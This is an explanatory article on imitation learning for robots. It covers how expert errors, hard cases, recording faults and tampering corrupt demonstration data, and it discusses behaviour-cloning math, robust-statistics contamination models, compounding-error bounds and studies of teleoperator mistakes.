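# How human demonstrations become corrupted training data: expert error, hard cases, recording faults and tampering

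## What is a human demonstration, and when is it corrupted?

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, means recording people doing a task and training a system to act as they did. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) describes it as developing a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, from examples that pair the two. Engineers use it when people can show the right behaviour more easily than they can specify it, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup. Developers also use it to train cars on human driving and language models on answers that people have written. The collections can be very large. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports about 207,000 hours of robot operation in the team's own records.

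A human demonstration is a record of a person doing a task, made to train a system by imitation. Suppose an operator steers a robot arm from a desk (engineers call this teleoperation) to pick up a mug and put it in a box. A computer writes a row of data to a file many times a second. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the manual of an open-source robotics library, gives an example of a row containing the robot's state, the action, the camera images and a timestamp. The sensor readings at that moment and the demonstrator's response form a state-action pair. At 30 rows a second, a 15-second demonstration yields 450 pairs, and 200 such demonstrations yield 90,000.

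### From records to a policy

Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to turn those pairs into a policy. It treats the task as ordinary supervised learning: given the state, predict the demonstrator's action. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, credit the method to Dean Pomerleau's work of 1988 on ALVINN, a neural network for steering a vehicle, and write its objective in this form:

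π̂ = arg min over π of (1/N) Σ −log π(a | s)

Here N is the number of state-action pairs, s is the recorded state in a pair, a is the recorded action, and π(a | s) is the probability that a candidate policy π gives to that action in that state. The minus sign and the logarithm turn this probability into a penalty, which is small when the probability is high and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The sum divided by N is the average penalty over all pairs, and "arg min" selects the policy with the lowest average, which is the trained policy π̂. The penalty is about 0.1 for an action with probability 0.9 and about 4.6, some 44 times as much, for one with probability 0.01, so a few pairs with very improbable actions can strongly affect training. For continuous actions such as joint angles, π(a | s) is a probability density, and if that density is a bell curve of fixed width,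 the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions.

The formula counts every pair equally and has no term for whether a was the right action, so it treats every recorded action as correct. Corruption matters because this relies on an assumption that fails, which the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states explicitly: the expert acts optimally, and the data are sufficient to infer the correct action in any given state.

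### One action on its way into the file

A demonstration goes through several steps before it becomes stored data, and something can be lost or go wrong at each. The operator perceives part of the scene, forms an intention and moves a control device. The robot follows the device, sensors measure the robot and the scene, and software stores the measurements. *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* (2016) uses two terms from older literature to describe this process. The "record mapping" covers which aspects of the demonstration the equipment measures and stores, and the "embodiment mapping" covers whether the learner can carry out the stored actions directly or must first convert them. Teleoperation largely removes the embodiment problem, because the operator steers the same kind of body that will later run the policy, but the record mapping can still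 cause problems.

Its first gap is between what the operator sees and what the robot's camera sees. Maniformer describes a test in which operators had to pick up a block, placed outside the robot's initial field of view, with the nearer of two hands. In one version the operators stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it directly. Policies trained on those recordings chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials, no better than chance. When the operators instead made the robot lean over and look before they chose a hand, the figure rose to 100%. The first set of operators had made no mistake, and the equipment had recorded their movements accurately. Maniformer attributes the failure to the recordings' lack of the visual cue that had prompted the robot's actions.

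The second gap is between the command and the movement. In a common arrangement, the operator moves a "leader" arm by hand, and a "follower" arm, which handles the mug, copies its joint angles, but never exactly. *HWAM* (2026) reports a mean difference between commanded joint positions and those measured after execution of 0.648° on ALOHA, a stationary two-armed platform, and 4.420° on a mobile humanoid. At the end of a half-metre limb, an error of 4.4° in a single joint displaces the hand by almost four centimetres. Contact adds to the difference, because the leader arm can keep moving when the follower's gripper stalls against the mug. *Beyond Implicit Force* (2026) treats the resulting discrepancy as a cue about touch that a policy may come to depend on.

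The word "action" can refer to different things in a dataset. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes robot models trained on the leader's positions because these preserve the operator's intended motion, including small anticipatory corrections that the follower tracks only with some lag. Other datasets store the measured motion, or actions that software has inferred from video. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) insist that commands, measured motion and inferred actions be kept distinguishable in the record. Any of the three can be used for training, but a file that presents one as another is wrong even if all its numbers are accurate.

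### Where corruption gets in

A corrupted demonstration is a record that differs from what a competent demonstrator meant to do, or from what happened. Liu and colleagues name four sources of corruption. An expert can make a mistake by accident, or because the situation is too hard, as in some medical diagnoses. Even when the expert acts well, the person or system recording the demonstration can contaminate the data, by accident or on purpose. They list these sources in two sentences of their introduction to motivate their method, and do not measure how common each one is. The list is still useful because each source enters at a different point in the process of producing a demonstration.

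| Source | Where it enters | In the mug task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Between the intention and the control device | The operator means to let go over the box and opens the gripper too early |
| Hard case | In what the operator perceives, and so in the intention | The rim of the box hides the base of the mug, and even a practised operator misjudges the height |
| Accidental recording fault | In the sensors, the clocks or the stored file | The camera images run several frames behind the joint readings |
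| Deliberate tampering | In the scene, the sensor's signal or the stored file | Someone edits the gripper values in a few dozen recordings |

When a demonstrator makes a mistake, the data usually records the wrong action accurately. Faulty equipment makes the record itself inaccurate, even if the action was good. Tampering can cause either problem, since an attacker might rewrite a file or contribute a real recording of harmful behaviour.

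### The formal definition

To prove results about training on corrupted data, Liu and colleagues used a definition that does not depend on the details of the corruption. It starts with N clean pairs from an expert policy. An adversary then picks any fraction ε of them, with ε below one half, and changes those pairs to any values. The learner receives all N pairs without being told which were altered. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs, the size used in several of their experiments, an ε of 0.2 lets the adversary change 12,000. The adversary represents the worst case and need not be a real person. The fraction must be below one half because, once the altered pairs are as numerous as the genuine ones, the adversary can make them match a second, equally consistent expert, and nobody could tell from the data alone which expert is real.

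Statisticians have an older and milder model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. In Huber's contamination model, each data point comes from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εZ, where P is the genuine distribution and Z is another distribution that supplies the outliers. Each point is drawn separately, from P with probability 1 − ε and from Z with probability ε. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) stresses that the corrupted points are independent of one another. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that the stronger kind of adversary, unlike Huber's, can inspect the actual sample before acting and can remove good points as well as add bad ones.

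The difference is large for demonstrations. Suppose the release of the mug takes up 10 of the 450 rows in each recording. Under Huber's model with ε at 2.3%, about ten bad rows land at random in each recording, and most releases survive nearly intact. An adversary who can corrupt the same number of rows can corrupt every row of the release, leaving no clean example of letting go in the dataset. Human error falls somewhere between the two. A one-second slip spoils 30 neighbouring rows, which breaks the independence that Huber's model requires, and Liu and colleagues themselves point out that successive moments of a demonstration depend on one another. The chance of error also varies across the dataset. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) describes a variant that lets every data point have its own probability of corruption. This seems a better fit for a dataset with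 some careless operators and some awkward moments, though one would have to know or estimate those probabilities.

Neither Huber's model nor the definition by Liu and colleagues refers to the source of the corruption. A slip, a late clock and an edited file count as the same corruption if they leave the same numbers. This makes a guarantee very general, since a method that withstands any change to a fraction ε of the pairs withstands all four sources up to that amount. But the definition does not specify how often people err, in which direction, or when. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the experts were software agents, and the researchers inserted extreme or random values as the corrupted actions to test their training method, robust behaviour cloning. Such results are better evidence about the mathematics of ε than about how human operators err.

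### Variety, slowness and missing situations

A policy can also fail when every record is sound, and it is easy to blame corruption for that.

People do the same task in different ways. One operator picks up the mug by the handle and another by the rim, and both are right. A policy trained on squared error tends towards the average of the two, so if handle and rim are six centimetres apart, the gripper closes three centimetres from either. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison on an insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre. Trained on the same data, a method that can represent several alternatives succeeded 83.3% of the time and squared-error regression 6.7%. Mixing demonstrations from different people can lower a policy's success rate even when they are all skilled. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained on 40 demonstrations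 from one experienced operator succeeded more often than policies trained on 40 from two experienced operators.

Guo and colleagues' experiments also show how slow demonstrations affect training. They used robomimic, a public collection of demonstrations whose makers labelled some operators "Better" and others "Worse", and measured how many demonstrations from the Worse pair were needed to match one from the Better pair. On Square, a simulated task in which the arm places a square nut on a rod, the Worse operators took 1.93 times as long on average. With the usual limit of 25 seconds per attempt, a policy needed 1.55 times as many of their demonstrations to reach the same success rate. With 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. Most of the gap on Square therefore came from the time limit, because the policies could do the task but did it slowly, as the operators had. On Can, where the arm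 moves a can from one bin to another, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the gap there must have another cause. The experiments covered only four operators and two simulated tasks, but the Square result shows that a low score under a time limit is poor evidence of bad data. Slowness can still cost money when someone is paying for the robot's time.

The dataset may also lack demonstrations of some situations. If the trained policy grips the mug slightly off centre and tips it over, and no operator ever did that, the recordings don't show what to do next and the policy's output is a guess. Gao and colleagues describe this as a limitation common to all behaviour cloning, because each action changes the states that follow and a small error can lead outside the recorded range. More recordings help, particularly recordings of recoveries. Deleting suspicious recordings can make the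 problem worse, because a clumsy demonstration in which the operator knocks the mug over and sets it upright may be the only one that shows how to recover.

That clumsy demonstration also shows why corruption is hard to establish from the data. Suppose one row of a mug recording shows the gripper opening eight centimetres above the box. The operator's hand may have slipped. The operator may have misjudged a depth that anyone would misjudge, or dropped the mug on purpose onto a cloth that the camera did not capture. The gripper's sensor may have reported an opening that never happened, or somebody may have edited the row afterwards. All five explanations can produce identical numbers. Telling them apart requires knowing what the operator meant or what the gripper did, and the file contains only commands and readings. A second camera or a note from the operator might provide that information,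 but it is harder to say whether analysis of the file alone can distinguish an error from an intention.

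## Which errors does a trained policy copy, and which cancel out?

What a wrong record does to a policy depends on how the training algorithm combines it with the right records of the same state.

Take one state in which the right action is 0.2, say a gentle turn of a steering wheel on a scale from −1 to +1. In 90% of the records the driver did that, and in the other 10% the driver turned the wheel fully, to +1. A policy trained on squared error picks the action x with the smallest average penalty:

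0.9(x − 0.2)² + 0.1(x − 1)²

The slope of this expression is 1.8(x − 0.2) + 0.2(x − 1), which is zero at x = 0.28, the average of the recorded actions. The policy's error is the share of wrong records times their distance from the right action, here 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. More data of the same kind does not remove this error, because it only brings the learned action closer to 0.28. The learned action typically lands within about 0.024 of that value with 100 records, and within about 0.0024 with 10,000.

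Now suppose that 10% of the records have the value +1 and another 10% have the value −0.6, which is equally far below 0.2. The average is 0.2 again, so the errors cancel. They still slow learning, because the average of a small sample is less certain, but they don't change the action the policy eventually learns. The errors have to cancel within each state, though. If drivers turn too far left on one bend and too far right on another by the same amount, their average error across the dataset is zero, but a policy trained on them learns both mistakes. Similarly, calibration offsets that average to zero across a dataset can fail to cancel within each state.

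An average is also sensitive to the size of an error. If a fault wrote the value 100 into 1% of the records, the learned action would be about 1.2, beyond the end of the scale. Liu and colleagues trained policies with ordinary behaviour cloning on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a fixed number of state-action pairs. The policies' reward fell drastically as the corrupted fraction of the data rose to 20%.

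### Majority and sampling

In the first example, a policy that outputs the most common action outputs 0.2, and the error disappears. This works as long as the right action is more common than any single wrong one. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who acts correctly with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from some noise distribution. One of its guarantees requires η(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any one action. This condition keeps the right action the most common, because the right action appears at least 1 − η of the time and each wrong one at most ηρ of the time. If people always make the same mistake, ρ is 1 and the error rate must stay below one half. If they spread their mistakes evenly over ten actions, the right action remains the most common until about 91% of the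 records are wrong.

Correct actions vary too, which can make a mistake the most common action. If 80% of the records are right but divide evenly among five slightly different angles, each angle has 16%, less than a mistake that recurs identically in the remaining 20%.

A third kind of policy samples each action at the frequency it had in the data. The logarithmic penalty used in behaviour cloning produces such a policy when the model is flexible enough. If the policy gives probability p to 0.2 and 1 − p to +1, the average penalty −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p) is smallest at p = 0.9. The policy therefore makes the full turn of the wheel one time in ten. Its actions still average 0.28, but it never turns the wheel by 0.28. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel either, because the policy repeats both at their recorded rates.

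### What current robot policies resemble

Most current robot policies are designed to sample their actions. *MARS Policy* (2026) contrasts older regression policies, which output one action for each observation, with generative ones such as diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into an action. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) says that modern policies are usually either diffusion-type models or transformers that generate actions piece by piece, and that both aim to reproduce the demonstrator's full range of behaviour. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, by the Maniformer team, gives the example of an image paired with a joint angle of 30° in some recordings and 34° in others. A regression policy trained with squared error learns a value in between, while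 a diffusion policy may produce either.

In practice the difference seems smaller. Lazzati and colleagues report that diffusion policies rarely produce several distinct actions for the same observation, and they found little sign of it in the policies they trained. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared generative policies with simpler ones on common benchmarks and concluded that the generative policies do not owe their success to representing alternatives. A two-step policy trained by regression performed about as well. But on the insertion task cited by Gao and colleagues, a method that could represent alternatives succeeded far more often than regression, so the task clearly matters. Current robot policies probably average small disagreements between demonstrations much of the time, but can reproduce a distinct wrong action when the data contain one. This is an inference from research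 on varied but successful demonstrations, and direct tests with planted errors would be better evidence.

Errors can also fail to average out because a camera almost never records the same image twice. The network can average actions only across similar images that it treats as the same state. If one careless operator worked only in the evening, under different lighting, a flexible network could learn to copy that operator's errors in evening light while still acting well in daylight.

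### The clean-up effect

In early experiments on behaviour cloning, some clones controlled a machine more smoothly than the people they copied. Donald Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie reported this "clean-up effect" in 1990, in work on balancing a pole. Claude Sammut, Michie and two colleagues saw it again in 1992 in "Learning to Fly", an experiment with a flight simulator. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes that experiment in detail.

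Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing, producing about 90,000 recorded control events. The researchers trained a separate autopilot for each pilot because the pilots flew differently. They divided the flight into seven stages and, for each stage, built a separate decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules) for each of the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. They then pruned the trees, removing branches that accounted for only a few examples, until further cuts made the autopilot fail. Bain and Sammut attribute the smooth flying to this pruning, which seems to have removed the pilots' inconsistent actions and their corrections after lapses of attention.

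The majority arithmetic predicts this result. The researchers had sorted the control settings into ranges, and a decision tree of this type normally outputs the most common range among the examples that reach the end of a branch, so occasional slips don't change the output. But the software also averaged successive control values before passing them to the simulated aircraft, to make the controls move gradually. That averaging must have produced some of the smoothness, and the published account does not separate its effect from that of the majority vote.

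Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, reviewed cloning experiments on pole balancing, flying, cranes and other tasks, and wrote that the effect had been "occasionally observed" in all of them. His own example shows that the effect does not always occur. He examined a clone trained on two ten-second recordings of a student balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The clone did the task well but reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as the student did.

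### Detours that survive training

The Maniformer team tested the same question on a real robot. Its right arm picks up a block and puts it down, and then its left arm does the same. The team trained four versions of π0.5, a robot model that takes images and instructions and outputs movements, on 100 demonstrations each. Demonstrations with pauses and detours made up 0%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the four training sets. On average, the wrist travelled 33% further in these demonstrations than in clean ones, and the joints had about 1.8 times the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

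| Measure | 0% detours | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of trained policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk in demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of trained policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Policy's time to final release (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

As detours rose from 0% to 80%, the average path grew by 0.215 metres in the demonstrations and 0.194 metres in the policy, so the policy copied about 90% of the extra distance. It copied only about 45% of the extra jerk. The task took 29% longer. Even the set with 20% detours slowed the robot by 13% while hardly changing the policy's jerk, so an inspector who looked only for rough movement would have missed the slowdown.

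Averaging explains the jerk result well, since jolts come at different moments and in different directions across recordings and so cancel out. Detours would also cancel if half went left and half went right, so either they tended to go the same way or the policy reproduced individual detours, as a sampler would. The published results don't show which, but they fit poorly with a majority rule, under which the policy should have learned the full detour from the 80% set, about 0.27 metres of extra path. Instead, its path length rose roughly in line with the average of its demonstrations. The experiment covers one task and one model, and the team cautions that some of its data-quality experiments rest on a single training run.

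### How errors compound

A policy that has learned an error has many chances to make it during a task. If it has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, about 63% of 100-step attempts will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Over the 450 steps of the mug demonstration, that rises to 99%. Many such errors are harmless, but one that takes the robot outside the recorded states makes further errors more likely, which researchers call compounding error.

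Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classical bound on a trained policy's loss in 2010. Let e be the average probability per step that the policy disagrees with the expert, measured in the states the expert visits. Let H be the number of steps, and suppose the policy can lose at most one point per step. The chance that the policy goes wrong somewhere along the expert's path is at most eH, and in the worst case it then loses a point on every remaining step, for a total of at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most eH². If e is 0.0001, the expected loss is at most one point on a 100-step task and at most 100 points on a 1,000-step task. They also constructed a three-state example in which the loss does grow with the square of H.

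*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recordings alone can scale better with the length of the task than many researchers had long concluded from this. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state and every step is scored, the loss from cloning with the logarithmic penalty grows only in proportion to H. If the total score has a fixed limit, such as one point for finishing the task, the loss does not depend on H at all. The proof is based on whole attempts. If two policies each always do the same thing in the same state, and both start in the same state, they follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement during an attempt is the same whichever of them is in control. An error rate measured on the expert's recordings therefore applies to the learner's own attempts without being multiplied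 by H.

The result requires a model that can represent the expert exactly and that uses the same parameters throughout the task, as neural networks normally do. If the expert's actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of H when every step is scored. Human demonstrators vary, so they are probably closer to this less favourable case.

Robots pose a further difficulty because a policy can match a word or a chess move exactly but a joint angle only approximately. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can then grow exponentially with H, even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away. They construct two systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the recordings, so any smooth, deterministic policy it chooses will destabilise one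 of them. The result need not hold for more complex policies. On their hard system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than squared-error cloning, and executing four or eight actions at a time (action chunking) reduced it further. More varied demonstrations also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends collecting them deliberately.

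These are worst cases, and the effects look milder in experiments. When Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated two-legged walker, which also has continuous actions, performance did not deteriorate as the task got longer. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), which used a scripted expert, found that compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest dataset tested, which had 100 demonstrations.

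These bounds compare the policy with the demonstrator who made the recordings, so a perfect copy of a demonstrator who errs counts as a success. Sriraman and colleagues asked how many noisy recordings a learner needs to match the same demonstrator without the errors. In the worst case, the number grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the error rate and H is the number of steps. At an error rate of 1%, this factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and about 23,600 for 1,000. A majority vote does not solve the problem, even though 99% of the actions are right, because each error can divert the rest of the recording. The later stages of a correct attempt therefore hardly appear in the data, which leaves few correct actions to vote on.

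One experiment trained small language models to add 31 numbers step by step. The demonstrator was another model, which had a 20% chance of making an error at each token (a word or symbol) and produced only noise after its first error. The learner learned nothing from ordinary cloning, even after more than a million interactions with the demonstrator. It reached perfect accuracy when it attempted the problems itself and asked the same noisy demonstrator what to do at each step, using a training objective that accounted for the noise. Ordinary cloning was the fastest method when the demonstrator made no errors. The setup is harsher than most human demonstrations, because a person who notices a slip can often correct it and carry on.

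## What mistakes do skilled people make when they demonstrate a task?

The noisy demonstrator in that experiment was a program that erred at a rate the researchers chose. Human errors have causes, and the cause often determines whether a person makes a different mistake each time or repeats the same one.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason classified errors by comparing what a person intended with what the person did. An error is a slip or a lapse if the plan was sound but its execution failed, and a mistake if the person carried out a plan that was wrong. *What do family physicians consider an error?*, which reviews definitions used in medicine, explains that in Reason's classification slips are observable actions that come from failures of attention, while lapses are more internal and come from failures of memory.

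An operator who opens the gripper too early over the box has made a slip. An operator who forgets to return the arm to its starting position before ending the recording has made a lapse. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, by Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025), gives a real example of a mistake from a user study. Participants taught a robot to move a milk carton from a storage box to a supermarket shelf. The sides of the box forced the robot to grip the carton from above, but it could not place the carton on the shelf with that grip, so it had to put the carton on a table and grip it again from the side. In a few trials, the participant moved the arm as intended but skipped the table and went straight for the shelf, a plan that could not work.

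*Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* also takes from Reason the division of mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based. An operator who grips a thin wine glass with the force that suits a mug makes a rule-based mistake, because they are applying a familiar rule in the wrong situation. If they have no rule for glass and guess wrong, the mistake is knowledge-based.

Practice should remove many mistakes, because experienced operators know which plans work, but it does less to prevent slips and lapses. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* uses a scheme from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in which slips and lapses occur in very familiar tasks that people can do without conscious attention. *Reducing number entry errors* adds that skilled users pay less attention to routine outcomes, so their errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

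The distinction matters for training because mistakes are usually systematic. A wrong plan produces the same wrong action every time someone follows it. Slips vary more in timing and direction, so they are more likely to cancel out, although a slip into an old habit can go the same way each time. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason also described mistakes as "much harder to detect", partly because people can disagree about what the right plan was.

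### What inspectors look for in robot recordings

*RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of about 310,000 demonstrations on six types of two-armed robot. People steered the robots in real time, and quality-control staff checked the recordings for twelve kinds of fault. Nine of these concern what the operator did, and the other three concern equipment: corrupted or frozen data, camera distortions, and an arm that shakes or oscillates.

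| Operator fault | What an inspector sees |
|---|---|
| Unintended contact | The gripper touches a cabinet or container during a routine movement |
| Unsmooth motion | Late release, repeated tiny adjustments, abrupt changes between phases |
| Re-grasping | Two or more attempts before the object is secure |
| Pre-grasp collision | The gripper bumps the object or its neighbours before the grasp |
| Failed placement | The object falls, tilts or lands outside the intended area |
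| Trajectory abnormality | Extra loops, detours or exaggerated corrections |
| Excessive speed | Grasping or placing far faster than people normally steer a robot |
| Non-standard operation | The recording ends before the arm is home, or the final pause is too short or too long |
| Target displacement | The robot pushes a bin or box that should have stayed still |

Hou and colleagues attribute operators' errors to fatigue, inconsistent habits, momentary distraction and outside disturbances. Their operators control two arms at once over long sessions, so the team rotates shifts and keeps the room quiet. Each cause should produce a different pattern of errors in the data. Distraction can cause an error anywhere in a recording, tired operators should make more errors towards the end of a shift, and a habit affects everything that one operator records. Hou and colleagues do not separate the errors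 by cause, but someone could try with a dataset that included the operator's identity and the time since their last break.

How soon operators tire depends partly on their equipment. In device tests reported in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, people worked an average of 62 minutes at an ordinary screen before reporting discomfort, and 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset. These figures, which measure discomfort rather than error, come from tests with nine sessions per device. The team excluded two headset sessions in which discomfort came within eight minutes.

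The nine categories describe what is visible on video, not the kind of error behind it. An operator may need a second attempt at a grasp because of a slip, such as closing the fingers too late, or a mistake, such as choosing a bad place to grip. The operator may also not be the cause. According to Hou and colleagues, recurring collisions before the grasp can indicate poor gripper alignment, while repeated excessive speed suggests that the operator is overcompensating.

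### How often operators err

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few error counts for skilled operators. The team labelled execution errors, such as empty grasps and dropped objects, frame by frame in two real-robot tasks. In parcel handling, 18 of 1,953 expert demonstrations (0.9%) contained an error. In a task where the robot picks up medicine bottles, shows their codes to a camera and stores them, 66 of 959 demonstrations (6.9%) did.

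The share of corrupted state-action pairs is much smaller than the share of affected recordings. The 18 parcel errors lasted a little under a second on average and covered 461 of about 794,000 frames, a corruption fraction of roughly 0.06%. These figures are best read as lower limits, because the dataset contains only demonstrations that ended in success and the labels cover only definite errors, not detours, hesitation or poor plans.

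People with little practice make far more errors. The 16 participants in the carton study taught the robot by moving its arm with their hands. Fourteen had never taught a robot by demonstration, and nine had never interacted with a robot. They demonstrated the whole task in one go (the "monolithic" method) and also in segments that they chose and could redo individually. Ajanović and colleagues recorded errors in 76% of monolithic trials and 54.54% of segmented ones.

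| Error | Whole task at once | In segments |
|---|---|---|
| Touching other objects while moving | 18.60% | 9.09% |
| Object moved by hand, or dropped | 16.27% | 12.12% |
| Moving too close to other objects | 13.95% | 3.03% |
| Moving the arm while grasping or releasing | 6.97% | 0% |
| Moving back and forth | 4.65% | 0% |

The 76% includes equipment faults as well as human error. The most frequent problem was a malfunctioning gripper, which affected 37.2% of the monolithic trials. The percentages also suggest a small experiment, with about 43 monolithic and 33 segmented trials, and the two methods did not differ significantly in how many attempts people needed to teach the task successfully. Still, every error in the table was less frequent when people taught in segments, which is consistent with long sequences straining attention and memory.

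*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with experts. Participants steered a simulated five-fingered hand to put a mug in a box, with 18.8 seconds per attempt and 100 attempts each. Six novices succeeded 53.3% of the time and four experts 90.0%. Another six novices, who saw the hand as a set of dots with only those on the thumb and index finger in colour, succeeded 73.5% of the time. Dots hide less of the mug than a solid hand does, and the coloured ones also brightened near it, so either change could explain the improvement. Simply colouring the dots on all the fingers raised the rate only to 58.7%. The groups were small and individual novices varied widely, but the results suggest that part of what looks like lack of skill comes from the display.

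### Errors that the controls cause

Even a skilled operator will overshoot if the video arrives late. If the robot's hand moves at 20 centimetres per second and the video is 200 milliseconds behind, the hand is already four centimetres past where the operator sees it. The operator stops too late, waits for the video to catch up, and steers back. The overshoot, the wait and the correction are all recorded as if they were part of the task.

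The Maniformer team writes the total delay between a command and the picture of its result as

T_total = T_ctrl + T_proc + max T_i + T_video

The terms are the time to transmit the command, the delay added by processing it, the response time of the slowest robot part that the task requires, and the delay of the video. Because the third term is a maximum, speeding up an arm doesn't reduce the delay if the task also requires a slower gripper. The software's running time is a poor guide to the delay it causes. Some filters that smooth the operator's movements take less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute, yet make the robot lag by more than 200 milliseconds at certain speeds of movement.

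To measure the effect of delay, the team added it to the controls while operators steered a simulated robot hand to random positions and orientations. With a target two centimetres wide, the average time rose from about 13 seconds with no added delay to 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds and about 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds. Below about 100 milliseconds, operators could hardly perceive the lag and reducing it further helped little, so the team recommends staying under that figure. Each condition had only ten trials, so the threshold is approximate.

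Operators also introduce pauses when they switch between control modes. If the same hand controllers drive the arms, waist, head and wheels, the operator has to move these parts one after another, and the arms stand still while the robot bends or drives. The Maniformer team tested three arrangements, with 30 runs of each on two tasks. In the first, the hand controllers did everything. In the second, software moved the waist to suit the positions of the hands and head. In the third, the operator's headset also steered the base and the head. The median time to pick something up from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot fell from 35.7 seconds to 26.7 and then 16.7, or 53% overall. For wiping two areas of a table, it fell from 27.0 seconds to 19.3 and then 15.3, or 43%. The team measured completion times but did not count pauses, so the results are only indirect evidence that switching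 causes them.

Experienced operators can also fail because a robot's controls are too stiff. A door handle moves along an arc, and if the operator's command strays from that arc, a robot that follows commands rigidly pulls against the hinge. In the Maniformer tests, experienced operators opened a door in 25 of 30 attempts with rigid position control and in all 30 with a controller that yields to force. The peak force fell from 120.5 to 34.6 newtons. In block stacking, where contact matters less, operators succeeded every time with both controllers.

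How people control the robot also affects the quality of their demonstrations. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to demonstrate three tasks in three ways: guiding the arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching), using a joystick, and making hand gestures that a sensor tracked. The robot then replayed each demonstration, usually at least three times. No policy was involved, so the replays' success rates reflect the quality of the recordings.

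| Task | Measure | Kinesthetic | Joystick | Gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | Replay success | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| | Demonstration length | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | Replay success | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| | Demonstration length | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Wrap a cable | Replay success | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| | Demonstration length | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |

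Each device had its own faults. Joystick users had to break a movement into separate shifts and rotations and think about which button to press, so their paths were segmented. Gesture users struggled with fine rotation, and the sensor sometimes lost track of their hands. People who guided the arm by hand could leave it in a posture that suited the current movement but not the next one. The joystick still did best on the peg, which needed little more than a straight approach from above, so no device was best for everything. Most failures on replay came from poor execution, such as slipping grasps and imprecise alignment, rather than from misunderstanding the goal. Some recordings lacked the final placement, which may have been a lapse. With only eight people, most of them new to at least one device, small differences in success rates mean little, but the differences in length are large.

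These findings limit what a developer can expect from training or replacing operators. If a delay makes every operator overshoot, the error is systematic, and hiring better operators will not remove it. The detour experiment also showed that the extra movement can persist after training.

### What operator skill does to the policy

The best-known measurements of operator skill come from the study that introduced robomimic. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, recorded six people: two experienced operators ("better"), two adequate ones ("okay") and two inexperienced ones ("worse"). Each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers trained one policy by plain behaviour cloning and another with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier moments and so gives the policy a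 memory. On Square, the task of placing a nut on a rod, the success rates were:

| Operators | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |

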